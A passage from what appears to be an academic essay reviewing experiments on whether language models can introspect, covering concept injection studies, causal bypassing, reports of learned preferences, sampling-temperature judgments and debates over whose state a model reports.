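Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can read its own output, so a later report could be based on what it had already written. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported detecting nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then changed its answer.

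At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and the most successful, so the much stronger models released since may do better. Among the weaker models, however, success was only weakly related to capability.

The model detected injected concepts best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and at strengths 2 and 4. With a weaker pattern, it usually detected nothing. With a stronger one, the concept dominated the response, so that injecting "poetry" produced "I find poetry as a living breath". Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success with every category of word. It rarely reported random patterns, even when they were as large as a concept at strength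 8 (9 of 100 trials). Injection at strength 2 didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so it doesn't simply make the model more agreeable.

Lindsey also ran three companion tests.

| What Lindsey did | What Opus 4.1 did | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Planted a word while the model read an unrelated sentence | Often named the word when asked what it was thinking about, and could still copy out the sentence | About two-thirds of the way through |
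| Put an odd word into the model's answer, having planted the same concept earlier | Accepted the word as intended more often than it otherwise did | Slightly over halfway through |
| Told the model to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence | Represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them | In the second half |

In the second test, planting the concept only after the odd word had appeared did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check what it had been about to say, rather than work out afterwards whether the word was likely.

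Because the tests depend on different layers, Lindsey suspects that several narrow mechanisms each support one kind of report. This would limit generality, since the model could report a planted thought and check its own intentions without being able to connect the two. But the layers alone are weak evidence for such a limit, because a single concept of itself could support different reports through different layers, just as a person uses different muscles to sign her name and to say it.

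### Right answers by the wrong route

Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have separately changed the model's choices and made it more likely to produce the phrase "risk-taker". In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention creates a state and also produces an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state.

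They point out that this could happen in any experiment that changes a model and then checks whether its self-description changes to match. The worry is obvious when a model names a planted concept, because adding the pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is. Morris and Plunkett thought that detecting an injection avoided the problem, since the pattern for bread is unrelated to the idea of having received one.

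A commenter on their post disagreed, suggesting that injection might incline a model to mention bread, and that "Yes, I detect an injected thought" would be a convenient way to start. The commenter compared this to a playwright who will win $1,000 if she can work the word "aardvark" into her play. When a surgeon in the play stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything, the playwright makes the patient say yes, because the patient can then describe an aardvark.

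Lindsey responded by changing the prompt so that a model that detected nothing had to talk about a concept of its choice. It could then mention the injected concept either way. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested two open models with a harsher prompt, which promised a reward for detecting an injection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The models still detected some injections, without any false alarms. A push to mention the concept therefore doesn't seem to explain detection, though it may well explain how models go on to name the concept.

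### How detection works

Macar and colleagues traced the process inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They found patterns of activity, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" when someone asks whether it detects an injected thought. An injection activates a very large number of other patterns, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. Each evidence carrier responds to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes".

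To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their no-injection values. The detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they made the model begin its answer with "Yes" and name a concept, its success rate fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detecting an injection and naming its content therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms.

The quietened gates count as a self-representation, but they needn't be part of a self-concept. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold. This wouldn't be causal bypassing, because the report would depend on the state it describes, but the program still couldn't think about itself.

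The low success rates may underestimate what these models can do. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They also used 400 concepts to train a single fixed adjustment to the model's activations. It raised detection of 100 other concepts by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. The same layers remained important, which suggests that the adjustment mostly unblocked an ability the model already had.

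The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from a particular stage of training. Before Gemma's developers trained it to act as an assistant, it reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after training on good answers alone.

### What the model detects

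Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of its wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers had no apparent connection to the injected concepts.

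In another version, the researchers had the model say the planted word before the question, as if by accident. This helped Qwen more with naming the concept than with detecting the injection. Correct naming also dropped sharply when they stopped adding the pattern before the model began to answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with an influential account in which people may notice that something is going on in their minds and then invent an explanation.

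Singh and colleagues doubt that the models can even recognize an injection as an injection. Instead of changing the activations, they sometimes told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. When the researchers allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. This suggests that what the models notice is very unspecific, though it doesn't prove that they have no access to their internal states, since one can notice a strange state without knowing where it came from.

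If detection doesn't depend on the content, the experiments fill less of the self row. An observer could then credit Qwen with only one thought about itself, roughly that something is odd, followed by a guess at the concept, rather than with hundreds of thoughts, one for each concept that could be in its mind.

### Reports about learned preferences

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a different kind of report. They used the earlier experiment in which models learnt to choose on behalf of fictional characters, training Qwen3-32B only on choices and testing it at two stages.

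| | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between its choices and the preferences it was meant to learn | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between its reports and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learnt to choose well long before it could accurately report how it chose. To find out what had changed, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting.

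The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate reporters may have stored the preferences too late in the network for the mechanism that produces reports to use them. Consistent with this, a smaller, 40-layer model reported more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

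This is some of the best evidence against causal bypassing that doesn't come from concept injection, because the accurate reports and the choices seem to have a common source. The evidence applies to the models as a group, since the similarity scores of the two kinds of model overlap. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports match its preferences but aren't caused by them.

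If the claim about layers is right, a model's self-reports could have a limit that doesn't depend on subject matter. The model could report a preference about hotels if training had stored it in an early layer, but not if training had stored it in a late one. It might have every concept it needed and still be unable to form the thought, much like Quilty-Dunn's thinker who runs out of memory.

Nobody has yet shown that one mechanism serves both kinds of report. Macar and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the mechanism they found is involved in anything besides concept injection. The gates probably don't help with preferences, since they work by promoting the answer "No" and Atkinson's models gave their preferences as numbers. The evidence carriers might help, and researchers could test this by disabling them in a model that reports its preferences accurately and checking whether those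 reports become less accurate.

### How much of its activity a model can monitor

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of its own activity a model can report. They adapted a technique from neuroscience in which people see a live reading of their brain activity and learn to control it. They showed a model sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 depending on the model's activations in response to the sentence, measured along one chosen direction. The model then had to label a new sentence.

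Llama 3.1 8B did best when the direction corresponded to the difference between moral and immoral behaviour. With other directions, it did better the more its activations varied along them. It always did much worse than an ideal observer of the same activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the states a model can monitor form a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than its activations as a whole.

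That looks like a domain limit that researchers could specify without asking the model anything. But if Llama has no concept of being high on the five-hundredth direction, its inability to think this of itself is not a gap in its self row, just as a person's inability to report the activity of a single neuron is not a gap in theirs.

The results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model was sorting sentences instead of monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues gave a basic classifier only the model's encoding of the words before any further processing. For directions chosen by how much the activations vary, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also created a direction from randomly assigned labels, so that it matched no meaningful difference between the sentences, and the model then did little better than always giving the more common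 label. If the model was only sorting sentences, the small space reflects which sorting rules it can learn from examples.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, could not tell how long its own reasoning was. This is a more promising candidate for a property that a model can apply to others but not to itself, though we would need to know whether DeepSeek-R1 can judge the length of another model's reasoning.

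### The dispute over sampling temperature

Some researchers accept a much weaker notion of introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. This definition still excludes some self-reports. When they asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this report as an imitation of what human writers say.

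They accept a different case involving sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They asked Gemini Pro 1.0, which had no direct access to this setting, to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low". At a high one, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and correctly answered "high". The temperature affected the model's report through the sentence it had written.

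Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard would count a person as introspecting when she learns from a thermometer that she had a fever while she slept. They argue that introspection requires privileged access, which they judge by comparing the model only with outsiders who use no more computation than it does.

They repeated the experiment with four newer models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting was. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's from the same information, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing.

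Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires accuracy, so the last result counts against these reports even under that definition. The result doesn't show that the definition is too weak. The thermometer example is better support for that claim.

The question of self-concepts depends on whether the model attributes the state to itself, so neither definition quite fits. Privileged access isn't necessary, since the person who reads the thermometer can still think that she has a fever. But a causal link alone isn't enough, because a model could correctly judge that a text came from a high temperature setting without connecting this with itself. The temperature experiments don't test whether the model makes that connection.

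### Whose state it is

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that a report is introspective only if it refers to a subject who has the state. She doubts that language models contain such a subject. Different parts of a model, perhaps in different data centres, may handle successive turns of a conversation, and little besides the written record connects them. Even a subject that lasted only a moment, she argues, would have to be no more likely to mistake whose state it was reporting than a person is to mistake whose toothache they feel. A model that judges temperature from a text could be right that some system had a high temperature but wrong that it was that system.

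Comșa and Shanahan partly anticipate the first objection by asking the model for the sentence and the judgment in a single response. The second objection rules out treating their case as introspection in Zakharova's sense, but it applies less directly to concept injection, where the report depends on the model's own activations rather than on a text that anyone could have written.

Even so, Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that models can make this mistake. They injected concepts into Qwen and asked it whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself. At other layers it answered "yes" more often about itself, so the signal has some connection to the first person. But at one of these layers it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of its coherent answers, and agreed that Donald Trump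 was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. The signal that something is odd seems to be partly assigned to whichever row of the combination table the question mentions.

It is also unclear whether "I" would refer to the network, the running copy of it, or the Assistant, the character that the network has learnt to play. Gemma detected injections most reliably when answering as the Assistant, but Macar and colleagues found that it still detected some when they put the question to the user's side of the dialogue instead. If the disturbance belongs to the network, it may not matter which character reports it. But if "I" refers to the Assistant, the model would have to represent the disturbance as the Assistant's and not the user's, and Lindsey leaves open whether models do this.

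Even if a model attributed a state to the right subject, the state would be part of a self-concept only if the model could recombine it in other thoughts. Lindsey's test with the odd word comes closest to showing this, because the model uses an earlier state to decide whether it meant to say the word. But this is only one use of the state, and it doesn't involve anyone else's intentions.

A better experiment would give the model a reason to use what it detects. Researchers could tell it that injected thoughts make arithmetic unreliable, then give it sums to do and a calculator that takes time to use. They would inject an unrelated concept during half of the sums, without asking about injections. They would also show it another model's answers and tell it which came from a model with an injected thought. If it used the calculator more often when it had received an injection, and distrusted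 the other model's answers only when that model had received one, it would be attributing the same property to itself and to the other model, and drawing the right conclusion about each. If an injection made it distrust everyone's sums, it would have detected that something was wrong without representing which model was affected.
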